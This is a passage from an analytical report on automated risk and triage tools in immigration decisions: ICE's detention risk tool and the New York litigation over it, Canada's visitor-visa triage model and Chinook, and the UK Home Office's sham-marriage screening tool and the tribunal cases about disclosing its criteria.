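| 2016 | 1,524 | 94% | Under 1% | 6% |
| 2017 | 2,969 | 97% | Under 1% | 2% |
| 2018 | 3,288 | 99% | Under 1% | 1% |

The software probably doesn't account for the whole change in 2015. The number of decisions halved, and if ICE was following its new priorities, the people it still arrested would have had more serious records on average. The table also shows that much of the fall had already happened under Obama, so comparing the whole period before June 2017 with the whole period after it, as Hausman did in his declaration, can't isolate the effect of the later edit.

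### What happened on 5 June 2017

The closest thing to an official reason for the 2017 edit is Executive Order 13768, which Trump issued that January. About three weeks later, his homeland security secretary, John Kelly, instructed officers to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of risk or criminal history. Koulish and Evans interpret the edit as writing that instruction into the software. The interpretation is theirs rather than ICE's, and ICE later denied ever having had a "No-Release Policy", according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

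Some officials were already overriding the tool more often before it was changed. Koulish and Evans found that the override rate in New York for people with a low public safety risk rose from about 15 per cent in February 2017 to almost 40 per cent in May. It then dropped in June, once the tool had stopped recommending release. The edit may merely have recorded a decision that officials had already made.

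Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, tested whether the edit had an effect of its own. He used a regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden jump in outcomes when a rule changes. The new president's orders and the mix of people arrested could explain a drift towards detention over several months, but they are much less likely to explain a jump between the first days of June and the days just after the 5th.

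He found that the chance of release, including release on bond, fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent. If officials had formed their own view of each case, the rate would have stayed at around 10 per cent and they would have recorded more overrides.

ICE had also cut by two-thirds the share of cases that the tool referred to supervisors, so it now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. For many of the people in these cases, the tool would previously have recommended release or made no recommendation, but officers followed the new advice almost as often as the old. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who tried to release someone against a recommendation.

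While the tool could still recommend release, officers rejected that advice well over half the time, but they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Automation bias alone doesn't explain this difference. In one study that Hausman cites, criminal court judges, by contrast, overrode 12 per cent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. He suggests that ICE officers may follow advice to detain because they answer to their superiors and lack a judge's independence.

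Officials did override the tool, but almost always to detain people it had recommended for release. An auditor who looked only at the overall override rate before June 2017 might have concluded that officials were exercising independent judgement. The release recommendations still had some influence even though officials usually rejected them, because an official had to give a written reason for detaining someone the tool had recommended for release. After the edit, officials instead had to give a written reason for releasing someone against a recommendation.

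The study can't separate the effect of the software change from that of any instruction ICE sent to its staff on the same day. ICE also changed the flight scores when it removed the release option, and Hausman couldn't tell how much of the effect came from each change. His data did not include nationality or race. The study also doesn't show how many of the additional detentions were mistakes, since nobody can observe whether a detained person would have absconded.

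### What the tool recommended instead

Hausman's declaration lists 233 people in New York whom the edited tool rated low risk for both flight and public safety in 2018 and the first nine months of 2019. The tool recommended detention for 27 of them and left the decision on the other 206 to a supervisor. The Intercept (2020) called the tool "rigged to provide only one solution: detention", which is close to the national picture but wrong about these low-risk people in New York.

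ICE detained 225 of the 233 without bond. In most of these cases the supervisor was not following any recommendation. But the edit had made it easier to detain low-risk people, because supervisors no longer had to override the tool and explain why.

From January 2013 to 5 June 2017, before the edit that ended its release recommendations, the tool recommended release for 599 of the 874 people in New York with low ratings on both scores. ICE released 348 of the 874 and offered bond to 61.

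### A missed objective or a different one?

Evans and Koulish argue that ICE stopped trying to measure risk but kept using the word "risk". Their best evidence is the flight score of February 2015. ICE gave decisive weight to the date that defined its enforcement priorities, and it stopped counting whether someone had fled during an earlier immigration case. An agency trying to predict flight would probably have kept using that history.

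They also note that the tool gave drunk driving as many points as homicide when recommending whether to detain someone, but counted it as a low or moderate offence when choosing how secure the detention should be. They take this as proof that ICE knew the higher score was inflated. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because someone who is dangerous when driving drunk can be harmless in detention.

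The date of entry might also have some value as a proxy for flight risk, because people who arrived recently may have fewer reasons to stay in one place. ICE could have tested this by comparing the court attendance of recent and earlier arrivals it had released. Evans and Koulish cite data showing that most migrants attend their hearings. That counts against treating recent arrivals as a high risk, but it doesn't show whether they abscond more often than other people.

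The regulations on discretionary detention require a case-by-case decision based on danger and flight risk, as Koulish and Evans point out, and a priority list can't replace that decision. In the government's defence, ICE had openly told its staff that the tool served enforcement priorities, which an elected administration is entitled to change, and the statute allows ICE to release people but doesn't require it to.

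The three main edits were different kinds of failure. In 2014 ICE partly replaced risk with agreement among its own staff as the tool's objective, perhaps sincerely believing that this made the tool more accurate. In 2015 it added its enforcement priorities to the flight score. In 2017 it cut the link between a low score and a recommendation to release, so the tool could not recommend release even if it perfectly predicted that someone would attend every hearing. If the administration wanted more detention, the edited tool did what its makers intended, and better predictions would not have brought it closer to the law.

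Mandatory detention can't explain the result, because in 2018 ICE's New York office denied release in 1,854 cases that its records did not mark as mandatory.

Evans and Koulish argue, in an analysis they call preliminary, that the tool made detention unconstitutional for hundreds of thousands of people because it recommended detention for reasons largely unrelated to danger or flight risk. Whether they are right depends largely on what supervisors did, since a supervisor who ignored the score and properly assessed the person could still have reached a lawful decision.

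### The New York lawsuits

In June 2018, Reuters reported the removal of the release option, about a year after it happened. The following month, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested ICE's records on the tool and its results, according to its page on NYCLU v. ICE. ICE refused, and the NYCLU had to sue to obtain the data that Hausman and others then analysed.

In February 2020 the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, an organisation of public defence lawyers, filed a class action on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office had arrested. According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, ICE had granted release to about 47 per cent of low-risk people before June 2017 and 3 per cent afterwards. (The 47 per cent includes people who were offered bond. Counted the same way, the later figure is just under 4 per cent.)

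The plaintiffs argued that ICE was detaining nearly everyone without making the individual decisions the law required. About a month later, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction ordering the New York office to end this practice and assess each person individually within 48 hours of arrest (ACLU, *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit*, 2020). The order concerned how ICE made its decisions, so officials could in principle obey it whatever the software recommended.

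The two sides settled in March 2022. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* describes the agreement as securing a fair release assessment for everyone ICE arrests in the area. ICE continued to dispute the allegations, and the court never issued a final judgment on them.

In March 2025 the same lawyers accused ICE of breaking the agreement. Their motion, summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), alleged that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 per cent. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the change of president had apparently not restored releases. But one release at that rate implies only about 400 to 670 decisions, and the rate doesn't show how many of these people the law required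 ICE to detain.

The tool may matter less if the Trump administration wins its Supreme Court case on detention without bond hearings. ICE would not need a risk score to justify detaining people it considers ineligible for release, and restoring the release recommendation would do little to help them.

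## Canada's visa triage, trained on officers' past approvals

Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications can approve part of an application, but only an officer can refuse one. ICE put the opposite limit on its detention score in 2017, when it stopped the score from recommending release. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, introduced the Canadian system for online applications from China in April 2018 and from India that August. It extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada in January 2022, according to an IRCC news release (2022).

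### Two visitors from Chengdu

Applicants must be both eligible and admissible, but the system deals only with eligibility, which is mainly about whether the visitor will leave Canada by the end of the authorised stay. Admissibility covers matters such as security, criminal records and health.

Mei, a hypothetical retired teacher in Chengdu, applies online to visit her daughter in Vancouver. She made the same trip three years ago and went home on time. The system first checks her application against "officer rules". IRCC's Beijing office wrote these rules using statistics and past trends, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which is based partly on released government records. The rules flag applications that have warning signs, such as a criminal record, or need extra documents, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. Mei's application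 triggers none of them.

The system then applies "model rules", which software derived from earlier applications. They put Mei in tier 1, and the system approves her eligibility. An officer checks her admissibility and makes the final decision. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) reports that officers are instructed not to reopen a tier 1 eligibility decision unless something relevant comes up in the remaining checks.

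Jun, who is 24 and has never been abroad, wants to attend his sister's wedding in Toronto. He triggers no officer rule either, but the model rates his application as medium complexity and puts it in tier 2, so an officer assesses both his eligibility and his admissibility. An officer would also assess both if the model had put the application in tier 3, for high complexity, or if an officer rule had removed it at the start.

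IRCC keeps the rules secret, so a real Mei or Jun might end up in a different tier. *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC*, a presentation by the department (Laferrière and McPherson 2019), gives the share of Chinese applications that took each path in the pilot. The officer rules removed 38 per cent of online applications. About 40 per cent went to tier 1, 11 per cent to tier 2 and 12 per cent to tier 3. Processing time for low-risk applications fell from 6 minutes 48 seconds to 52 seconds.

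### What the model learned

The model predicts what an officer would decide. It is a decision tree, which sorts past applications with a series of either-or questions until each application falls into one final group, called a leaf. The software looks for leaves in which officers consistently reached the same decision and turns them into rules. IRCC sets the confidence threshold each rule must meet.

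Nalbandian writes that IRCC trained the models on applications approved between 2015 and 2017. The data must also have included refusals. A model trained only on approvals could not learn to tell the two apart, and a government peer review discussed how IRCC handled the small number of refusals.

An invented example with two leaves shows how a prediction of approval can differ from a prediction of compliance:

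| | Returning visitors | First-time visitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved by officers | 995 (99.5%) | 900 (90%) |
| Later overstayed | 40 (4% of those approved) | 18 (2% of those approved) |
| Result with a 99% threshold | Automatic eligibility approval | Officer review |

Officers in this example trust returning visitors too much, and the model reproduces that error. Returning visitors may well be more reliable in reality, but a model trained on approvals would favor them even if they weren't.

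IRCC could not have trained the first models on complete records of overstays, because it had none. According to IRCC's staff guidance, *Temporary residents*, officers have had access to all land exit records only since February 2019 and all air exit records only since June 2021. Earlier records are not available.

The department did collect some information about what visitors did. In 2019 Laferrière and McPherson described the machine as "automatically adjusting" its factors using feedback about visitors who broke the rules. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* now describes a system that never creates or uses new rules on its own, which doesn't fit easily with the 2019 description. According to Nalbandian, IRCC tracked adverse behaviour by people it had admitted and used it to decide whether the model needed changing, which may reconcile the two. Using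 this information would bring the system closer to the legal test, but before 2021 an overstayer who avoided official attention could easily have looked like a success.

Predicting approvals is reasonable if the aim is to save officers' time, because a full review adds little when an officer would almost certainly approve the application anyway. The Canadian model uses past decisions to remove scrutiny, unlike the British streaming tool, which directed scrutiny at groups partly because officials had refused them before.

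When the system approves Mei's eligibility in tier 1, it saves time, but it also settles the legal question of whether she will leave Canada, unless an officer later reopens it. Canadian law has allowed officers to use electronic systems for such decisions since 2017. The model's objective suits imitating officers, but it is misspecified as a test of compliance wherever officers have been systematically wrong.

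### Can an approval-only system do harm?

IRCC's argument is strongest when it compares how applicants are treated now with how they were treated before 2018. An officer would have assessed Jun's application in full then, as one does now. He may even benefit from the automation, because at the pilot's rates it saves nearly 40 hours of work for every 1,000 applications. That is enough to give each of the 600 applications outside tier 1 almost four more minutes of an officer's time.

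IRCC could also use those hours to cut costs or take on more applications. Laferrière and McPherson listed lower staff costs per file as a benefit, and faster service only as a potential one. If IRCC does either, Jun waits as long as before while Mei gets her visa sooner. If IRCC then plans its staffing as though most applications are quick to process, he could wait longer.

The comparison between applicants is less favourable to IRCC. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the deserving applicants they assess, and two nationalities each send 100 deserving applicants. Officers would wrongly refuse five from each. If the model approves the eligibility of 80 applicants from the first nationality and none from the second, officers will assess only the remaining 20 from the first and wrongly refuse one, but will still wrongly refuse five from the second. The second group is no worse off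 than before, but its members are now five times as likely to be wrongly refused as equally deserving applicants from the first.

Automation also changes what officers see. If officers would refuse 150 of 1,000 applications, but only four of the 400 in tier 1, they would refuse about one in seven when giving every application a full review. Once the system removes tier 1 from those reviews, they would refuse about one in four. An officer who gets used to weak applications might become more suspicious of everyone, or might be relieved to find a fairly good one.

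One of IRCC's own checks provides some evidence on this. Each day, according to Nalbandian, officers fully assess 10 per cent of tier 1 applications without being told that the model has approved them. From the launch until February 2020, the officers agreed with the model 99 per cent of the time. If these applications arrive mixed in with the others, officers can evidently recognise a routine one without being told. The result is less reassuring for Jun, because the check doesn't cover borderline applications like his.

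The 99 per cent figure measures agreement between officers and a model trained to imitate them. It does not measure how many approved visitors overstayed. It is also less impressive if officers approve most applicants anyway. If they approve 95 per cent, a system that approved everyone would agree with them 95 per cent of the time.

The blind check could prevent a feedback loop. The peer reviewers endorsed retraining the model every three months. If IRCC counted the model's own approvals as new officers' decisions, a rule that favoured returning visitors would seem more accurate after each retraining, much as a Dutch favourable profile can sustain itself. For tier 1, IRCC could avoid this by retraining the model only on the randomly checked 10 per cent, which officers decided independently. It is not publicly known whether it does.

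### The impact assessment

IRCC published an algorithmic impact assessment of the system on 21 January 2022, three days before it announced the extension to all countries. The assessment is a questionnaire that departments complete about their own systems under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which came into force in 2020, after the pilot had begun.

IRCC's answers placed the system at level 2 of 4, meaning that its effects should be moderate and reversible. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer, according to *Is This Not Enough?*, the University of Toronto study. IRCC reported that the algorithm was not difficult to interpret and that it had procedures for testing bias, recording changes and logging overrides. Many of the supporting documents are not public. IRCC also reported that officers receive neither the triage rules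 nor the system's analysis of an application. An officer who has to assess eligibility can still guess that the system probably didn't approve the application's eligibility, because at the pilot's rates only about 40 of every 640 applications that officers review in full would be blind checks from tier 1.

On the effect on individuals' rights and freedoms, IRCC chose "little to no impact". It gave the same answer for a related system that sorts work permit applications from people already in Canada, using only rules written by staff. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for that system shows how the questionnaire turns answers into points:

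| Question about the work permit system | IRCC's answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the stakes of the decisions very high? | Yes | 4 |
| Will the system make assessments that require judgement or discretion? | Yes | 4 |
| Effect on people's rights or freedoms | Little to none | 1 |
| Effect on their economic interests | Little to none | 1 |
| Effect on the environment | Little to none | 1 |

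The work permit system received a raw impact score of 52, a mitigation score of 35 and the same level 2 rating as the visitor visa system. IRCC explained the low scores for individual effects by noting that the tools could only approve eligibility, and concluded that the tools themselves caused no negative impacts. It therefore counted the software's direct effects on an applicant but not how an applicant fares compared with someone the software approves.

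Level 2 allows decisions without direct human involvement, so IRCC exceeds this requirement by having an officer make the final decision on every visitor visa. But IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* notes that a tool needs no assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision about a client. The department's study permit triage has no assessment for that reason. The British streaming tool and the Dutch visa profiles would arguably have been exempt too, since their operators insisted that the tools only distributed work.

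### The 2018 peer review

The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the model before the launch. It called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and praised the decision tree for its transparency. Its reviewers examined how IRCC had separated training data from test data and dealt with the shortage of refusals. One method was under-sampling, which leaves out some approvals so that refusals make up a larger share of the data.

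The reviewers also suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. An official told Nalbandian that the less transparent models had performed only slightly better.

The review mainly concerned the quality of the modelling, not how officers had made the decisions the model learned from. Nalbandian also objects that the research council is part of the same government as IRCC. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the 2018 review doesn't cover everything in the directive, which the government introduced a year later. When IRCC extended the system to the rest of the world in 2022, it published that same review, done when the model handled only China and India.

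IRCC also told Parliament about its checks for discrimination in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). They included a review of the rules for discriminatory effects, a legal review and a Gender-Based Analysis Plus, the federal procedure for considering how a policy affects different groups. But the Toronto researchers found that the impact assessment referred explicitly to bias testing on gender and did not substantially address nationality or applicants' finances.

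### Chinook

The triage system is separate from Chinook, a tool that IRCC also introduced in 2018, though critics often confuse the two. Chinook uses Microsoft Excel to display information from the department's case management system in a spreadsheet, so that an officer can look at many applications at once. It also offers standard refusal wording that officers can adapt.

Mach (2026) recounts in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* that most immigration lawyers learned about Chinook in July 2021, when an IRCC manager described it in an affidavit for a case about a refused study permit. In a reply to Parliament, IRCC (2024) called it "simply a spreadsheet tool" without artificial intelligence or advanced analytics. The department lists it as a processing aid that does not use rules, sort applications or recommend decisions.

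Chinook can still influence decisions. An officer who relies on the spreadsheet may miss something in the supporting documents, although the software displays a warning that it does not replace reading them. Ready-made wording may also make refusals quicker to write.

IRCC's description of Chinook as a spreadsheet is accurate, but it omits that Chinook can also display warnings that began with another algorithm. IRCC's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool searches past applications for patterns linked to bad outcomes, such as misrepresentation, then looks for them in new ones. These patterns can become "risk indicators" in Chinook. According to evidence summarised in a Federal Court ruling (2024), the tool's adverse categories included "potential refugee claimant", so Canada, like the Netherlands, seems to treat a possible asylum claim as a risk. There was also evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias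 process between the tool's findings and the indicators that officers see.

### What applicants can find out

The Toronto researchers compared IRCC's impact assessment and the peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, three of which specifically concerned visitor visas: reasons for refusal, delays, and when or how to apply. They then coded the posts on those three topics by hand.

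They describe three asymmetries between the official account and applicants' experience:

- Epistemic: IRCC can inspect the rules, while applicants guess at them by comparing refusals. One post concerned a traveller with a four-hour layover in Canada whose finances an officer had found insufficient. He had declared C$1,500 for the stopover, and the post asked, "Is this not enough?"
- Jurisdictional: IRCC presents the process as uniform, but applicants suspect that their nationality, travel history or visa office affects how it treats them.
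- Temporal-relational: IRCC rates the effects as moderate and reversible, but a delay can mean that parents miss a wedding or a birth. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her in November and feared that another refusal would hurt their later chances.

The study is good evidence that the published documents don't answer applicants' questions, but weak evidence about what the triage system does. The three topics made up only about 5 per cent of the posts, or roughly 160, and the researchers did not treat them as representative. They had no data on which tier any of these applicants had been in. An officer refused the traveller with the layover, and the model may not have influenced the decision.

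Even lawyers with access to clients' files often can't tell whether automated triage played a role. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Yameena Ansari said the records available to applicants contain no simple note of this, and that applicants have no formal way to challenge their classification. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed had seen language about risk indicators only a handful of times in thousands of cases. She also cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application.

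This secrecy appears to conflict with the directive's rules for level 2 systems. When a department denies someone a benefit, it must explain in plain language what role the system played and what output it produced. IRCC might reply that an officer makes every refusal without using the system's output, which is a reasonable reading if being left out of tier 1 makes no difference to an applicant. Karina Juma, who co-founded a group that monitors AI in immigration, disputes this in Mach's article, arguing that sorting or presenting information in a way that changes the outcome is effectively a recommendation.

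IRCC told New Canadian Media that officers assess applications consistently "regardless of country of origin", and that its tools are "primarily rules-based" and don't make or alter decisions. It also pointed to its published assessments and to the written reasons that refused applicants receive. But on its website, the department lists the visitor visa model under "Automated decision making" and explains that some tools make decisions to approve all or part of an application. The model does follow rules, but software derived many of them from past decisions.

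### In the Federal Court

Applicants have repeatedly asked the Federal Court to overturn refusals because of IRCC's technology, usually Chinook. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews the main rulings. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input for a decision, though IRCC denies Chinook can do this. The judge held that the use of artificial intelligence was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. In *Raja* (2023), the court rejected a similar challenge because the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. In *Luk* (2024), according to Meurrens Law, the court held that processing applications with algorithms or artificial intelligence is not unfair in itself.

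Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. The court set aside a refusal in *Safarian* (2023) because its largely standard wording was illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the court found that an officer had not properly considered a student's explanation of her plans. The judge noted that the officer had used Chinook but did not find that it had caused the mistake.

*Mehrara* (2024) examined Chinook most closely. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian chemical engineer who had run a production business, wanted to study management in Canada so she could start another. An officer refused her a study permit, partly because the plan didn't seem a logical career step. Her lawyers argued that the court could not review the decision properly without the Chinook spreadsheet, the officer's working notes and any risk indicators. IRCC could not produce them because it deletes such material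 every day.

Justice Battista overturned the refusal because the officer had not explained why she rejected Mehrara's detailed evidence. But he found no unfairness in the use of Chinook, because the records showed no risk indicators in Mehrara's case and he could identify the officer's mistake without the spreadsheet. He warned that deleting the spreadsheets daily "may not reflect best practice", particularly where risk indicators are present.

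Under the ruling, future applicants have to connect the technology to a specific mistake, but IRCC may have deleted the records that would show the connection. An applicant with a strong application can still win without those records if the officer's written reasons are poor. The records matter most to applicants whose refusals look reasonable on paper but began with a misleading flag.

These cases reveal little about the triage model. If Jun sued, the case would be about the officer's reasons for refusing him, and he might never learn his tier. A witness told a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that court decisions on visitor visa refusals from China and India had never mentioned artificial intelligence "because no one knew" how large a role it played.

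### Outcomes by nationality

Before 2016, IRCC published approval rates every quarter. According to openparliament.ca, another witness told the committee that much of the relevant data now reaches the public only because individuals request it and share it online.

The best-known disparity is in study permit approvals. In 2022 a parliamentary committee investigated why approval rates for French-speaking African students had fallen as low as 27 per cent, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. By 2023 the rate was 34 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for English-speaking Africans. These figures can't show whether the visitor visa model is biased, because IRCC sorts study permit applications with a different tool that uses only rules written by officers.

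New Canadian Media reported in 2026 that no comparable independent review had examined whether the newer triage system produced unequal outcomes. Such a review would need approval rates and waiting times for each nationality in each tier, as well as the results of the blind checks. It could also now use exit records to measure how often visitors overstay after the model approves them. If one nationality rarely reached tier 1, the reviewers would still have to determine whether its applications were more complicated or whether the model had learned from officers who refused too many of them.

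## Britain's marriage and enforcement tools

Unlike Canada's immigration department, the Home Office has released figures on how often a triage tool flags people of particular nationalities. Since April 2019 this tool has screened couples who give notice of marriage and flagged those whom officials should investigate for a sham marriage. The Public Law Project (PLP), a legal charity, got the figures through a freedom of information request made in November 2020. Privacy International, a campaign group, later used similar requests to find out about a second tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases for enforcement staff to pursue. The Home Office has fought to keep the criteria of both tools secret.

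### What a fail sets off

Registration officials must refer a couple to the Home Office if one partner lacks secure immigration status or proof of an exemption. Referrals from England and Wales go into the automated tool, while officials sort those from Scotland and Northern Ireland by hand, using the same risk factors. Couples who pass can marry after the usual 28 days' notice, but officials extend the notice period for those who fail and investigate them. The Home Office treats a fail as raising "a reasonable suspicion that the relationship is not genuine", according to guidance quoted in the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024). That is very close to the legal threshold for opening an investigation, so the tool does more than prioritise cases.

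Public Law Project's *Written evidence (NTL0046)*, which the charity sent to a parliamentary committee in 2021, describes what happens next. Officials ask the couple for more information, and often for an interview and access to their home. A couple who refuse can't marry. If officials decide the marriage is a sham, the couple can still marry, but one or both may face removal from the country. According to CHRGJ, a human rights centre, even a genuine couple must start again if officials rule they failed to comply.

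Records obtained by openDemocracy show 107,432 referrals between 2016 and 2022. About 92,000 couples passed within the notice period. Officials extended the period for about 15,000 others and found 1,319 sham marriages, or roughly one for every eleven extended cases. That rate is low for a group in which every couple was supposed to be under reasonable suspicion. It is not the tool's error rate, because the records include three years before the current version, and some couples may have dropped their plans before officials reached a finding.

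### The undisclosed training label

The Home Office has automated some of this sorting since March 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021) reports that the department used machine learning to develop the 2019 version from referrals made over an unspecified three-year period. According to Legal Action Group's *Automated decision-making risks to fairness*, the tool is a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, whereas Canada's system uses one.

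A reviewer would want to know which recorded outcome the Home Office fitted these trees to. In its equality impact assessment, the department wrote only that the tool drew on "historic outcomes and associated data on sham marriages". There are two obvious candidates, and openDemocracy's figures give a rough idea of how much they differ:

| Possible label | What the tool would learn to predict | Examples in three years, at the 2016–2022 average |
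| --- | --- | --- |
| An official's finding, after an investigation, that a marriage was a sham | Which couples investigators would judge to be shams | About 570 |
| An official's earlier decision to investigate | Which couples officials used to suspect | About 6,400 |

The department's wording favours the first reading, that the label was the result of an investigation. It described the model as "predicting the likelihood of sham marriages", and "outcomes" suggests the end of an investigation. Elsewhere in the assessment, it wrote about how features correlate with "a pass or fail of the triage", which would fit the second reading, that the label was the decision to investigate, though this may just be loose drafting. If the second reading is right, the objective was badly misspecified, because the tool would reproduce suspicions that investigators mostly failed to confirm. Even a finding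 of a sham is an official's judgement, and few if any of these cases would have been proved in court.

How the Home Office treated uninvestigated couples in the training data also matters. Suppose 1,000 referred couples have a ten-year age gap, another 1,000 have a five-year gap, and 20 couples in each group are shams. Officials distrust large gaps, so they investigate 300 couples from the first group and 100 from the second, chosen at random within each. They find six shams in the first group and two in the second. If the Home Office trained the tool on all 2,000 couples and counted the uninvestigated ones as genuine, the larger gap would look three times as risky. If it used only the 400 investigated couples, both groups would show the true rate of 2 per cent.

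Restricting the data in this way wouldn't help if officials also investigated couples with a large age gap more harshly, and so declared more of their marriages shams. Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist, raised this possibility in evidence for PLP, and the First-tier Tribunal quotes his evidence at length in *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023).

### Unequal results without nationality as an input

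Nationality is probably not one of the tool's inputs. The Bureau reported that, according to the equality assessment, the triage process used nationality data but did not decide the outcome on nationality alone. However, two witnesses who had read the redacted assessment told the First-tier Tribunal that the Home Office had ruled out nationality as a criterion, and the BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* reports the same denial. The accounts may be compatible if "triage process" includes the referral stage, where a person's nationality helps determine whether registrars must refer the couple.

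The results still differ a great deal by nationality. Joseph Tomlinson, a law professor at York and PLP's former research director, read these figures from an incompletely labelled graph in the assessment:

| Nationality of at least one partner | Share of couples who failed | Couples triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Albanian or Romanian | 20 to 25% | Over about 1,250 for each |
| Bulgarian or Greek | 20 to 25% | Under 500 for each |
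| Pakistani | About 15% | Over about 1,250 |
| Indian | About 10% | Over about 1,250 |

The disparate impact ratio between Albanians and Indians is therefore at least 2. With more than a thousand couples in each group, chance can't explain that gap. The Greek and Bulgarian rates are less certain. If the graph covered 200 Greek couples, for example, a measured rate of 22 per cent would be consistent with a true rate from about 16 to 28 per cent.

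A tool that has no information about nationality can produce such gaps through its other inputs. The Home Office has disclosed three of the original eight: a registrar's observation of unusual behaviour, the number of trips the couple have taken together, and the difference in their ages. A much simpler, hypothetical tool might fail every couple who have never flown together and whose ages differ by more than eight years. Suppose 40 per cent of couples in each of two nationalities have such an age gap, and that the gap is unrelated to whether they have flown together. If half of the first nationality's couples have never flown together, 20 per cent of that nationality's couples fail. If a quarter of the second nationality's couples have never done so, 10 per cent fail. All of the couples who fail could be genuine. Someone with an expired visa can't easily fly abroad and return, so a lack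 of shared trips may reveal more about a partner's immigration status than about the relationship.

The registrar's observations are a more direct way for nationality to influence the score. The Home Office reported that the most powerful features concerned interactions between the couple, and it defended the observations by saying that registrars meet many couples and can spot unusual behaviour. Experience may well help, but what looks unusual depends on what a registrar is used to, and Binns warned that registrars might unconsciously mark down couples who interact in ways specific to their culture or religion. If so, a registrar's reaction to a couple's nationality would still affect the score even if nationality were not an input.

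Leaving nationality out can also reduce accuracy for minorities. In Binns's example, a large age gap might be associated with sham marriages in most of the population but with genuine ones in a community where such gaps are normal. A single model fitted to everyone would learn the majority's pattern. A separate model for the minority might correct this, but it would require the Home Office to use nationality openly.

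Nationalities may also differ in how many of their marriages are shams. At the time of the assessment, Britain still exempted most European citizens from the referral rules, so a Greek in these figures was usually marrying someone from outside Europe. Such a marriage could give the partner a right to live in Britain under EU law, which made it attractive to anyone arranging shams. PLP's own comparison doesn't settle the matter. Tomlinson suggested that each nationality's share of failures might be expected to match its share of Britain's migrants, but migrants differ in how often they marry and whom they marry. The failure rates among couples already referred are better evidence of a disparity, though they don't show its cause. The legal change after Brexit also casts doubt on the tool, since patterns from the old referrals may no longer hold.

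The Home Office told the Bureau that the system was "not indirectly biased". In the assessment, it acknowledged that some nationalities were more likely to fail and explained that the relevant combination of criteria was more common among their couples. It described this as "a record of those nationalities involved" rather than indirect discrimination in itself. This answer is weak because indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral test disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, and the department explained how the disadvantage arose without justifying it. Its better argument was that the tool was meant to replace hand-written rules that left more room for explicit discrimination. Published failure rates for both systems could show whether the model treats nationalities more equally than those rules did.

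### The lawsuits over the criteria

PLP wanted the full list of criteria, but not their weights. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information and data protection, sided with the Home Office (ICO, 2022). PLP then lost in the First-tier Tribunal in February 2023 and in the Upper Tribunal a year later.

The central dispute was about gaming. The Home Office argued that gangs who arrange sham marriages would use the criteria to coach their clients. Tomlinson replied that people can't alter fixed traits, that gaming often takes a lot of effort, and that nobody could be sure of the result without knowing the weights. The department had itself disclosed that shared trips were a criterion, which a couple could fake by buying tickets. Judge Citron, who saw the full list in a closed session of the Upper Tribunal, thought that PLP's witnesses had paid too little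 attention to organised dishonesty. A gang can get around a fixed trait such as age by pairing people of similar age.

He was right that organisers have options an individual lacks, but those options also weaken the case for secrecy. The Home Office must tell every referred couple whether it will investigate them, so someone who arranges dozens of marriages can gradually learn what passes, while a genuine couple learn only the decision in their own case.

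The First-tier Tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination". PLP emphasised this, but the Home Office was not a party to the case, and the tribunal was ruling on disclosure rather than equality law. The tribunal also doubted that the criteria would help anyone understand the discrimination, because bias could equally arise when registrars refer couples. Referral patterns could explain why many Albanians reach the tool, but they are a weaker explanation for why a larger share of them then fail.

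PLP also asked for the analysis behind the nationality graph. The Home Office said that no further review existed. The First-tier Tribunal thought more information probably did exist but ruled the request out of scope. The Upper Tribunal ruled against PLP on this point, holding that the First-tier Tribunal had no power to consider the request because the ICO had forgotten to address it in its original decision.

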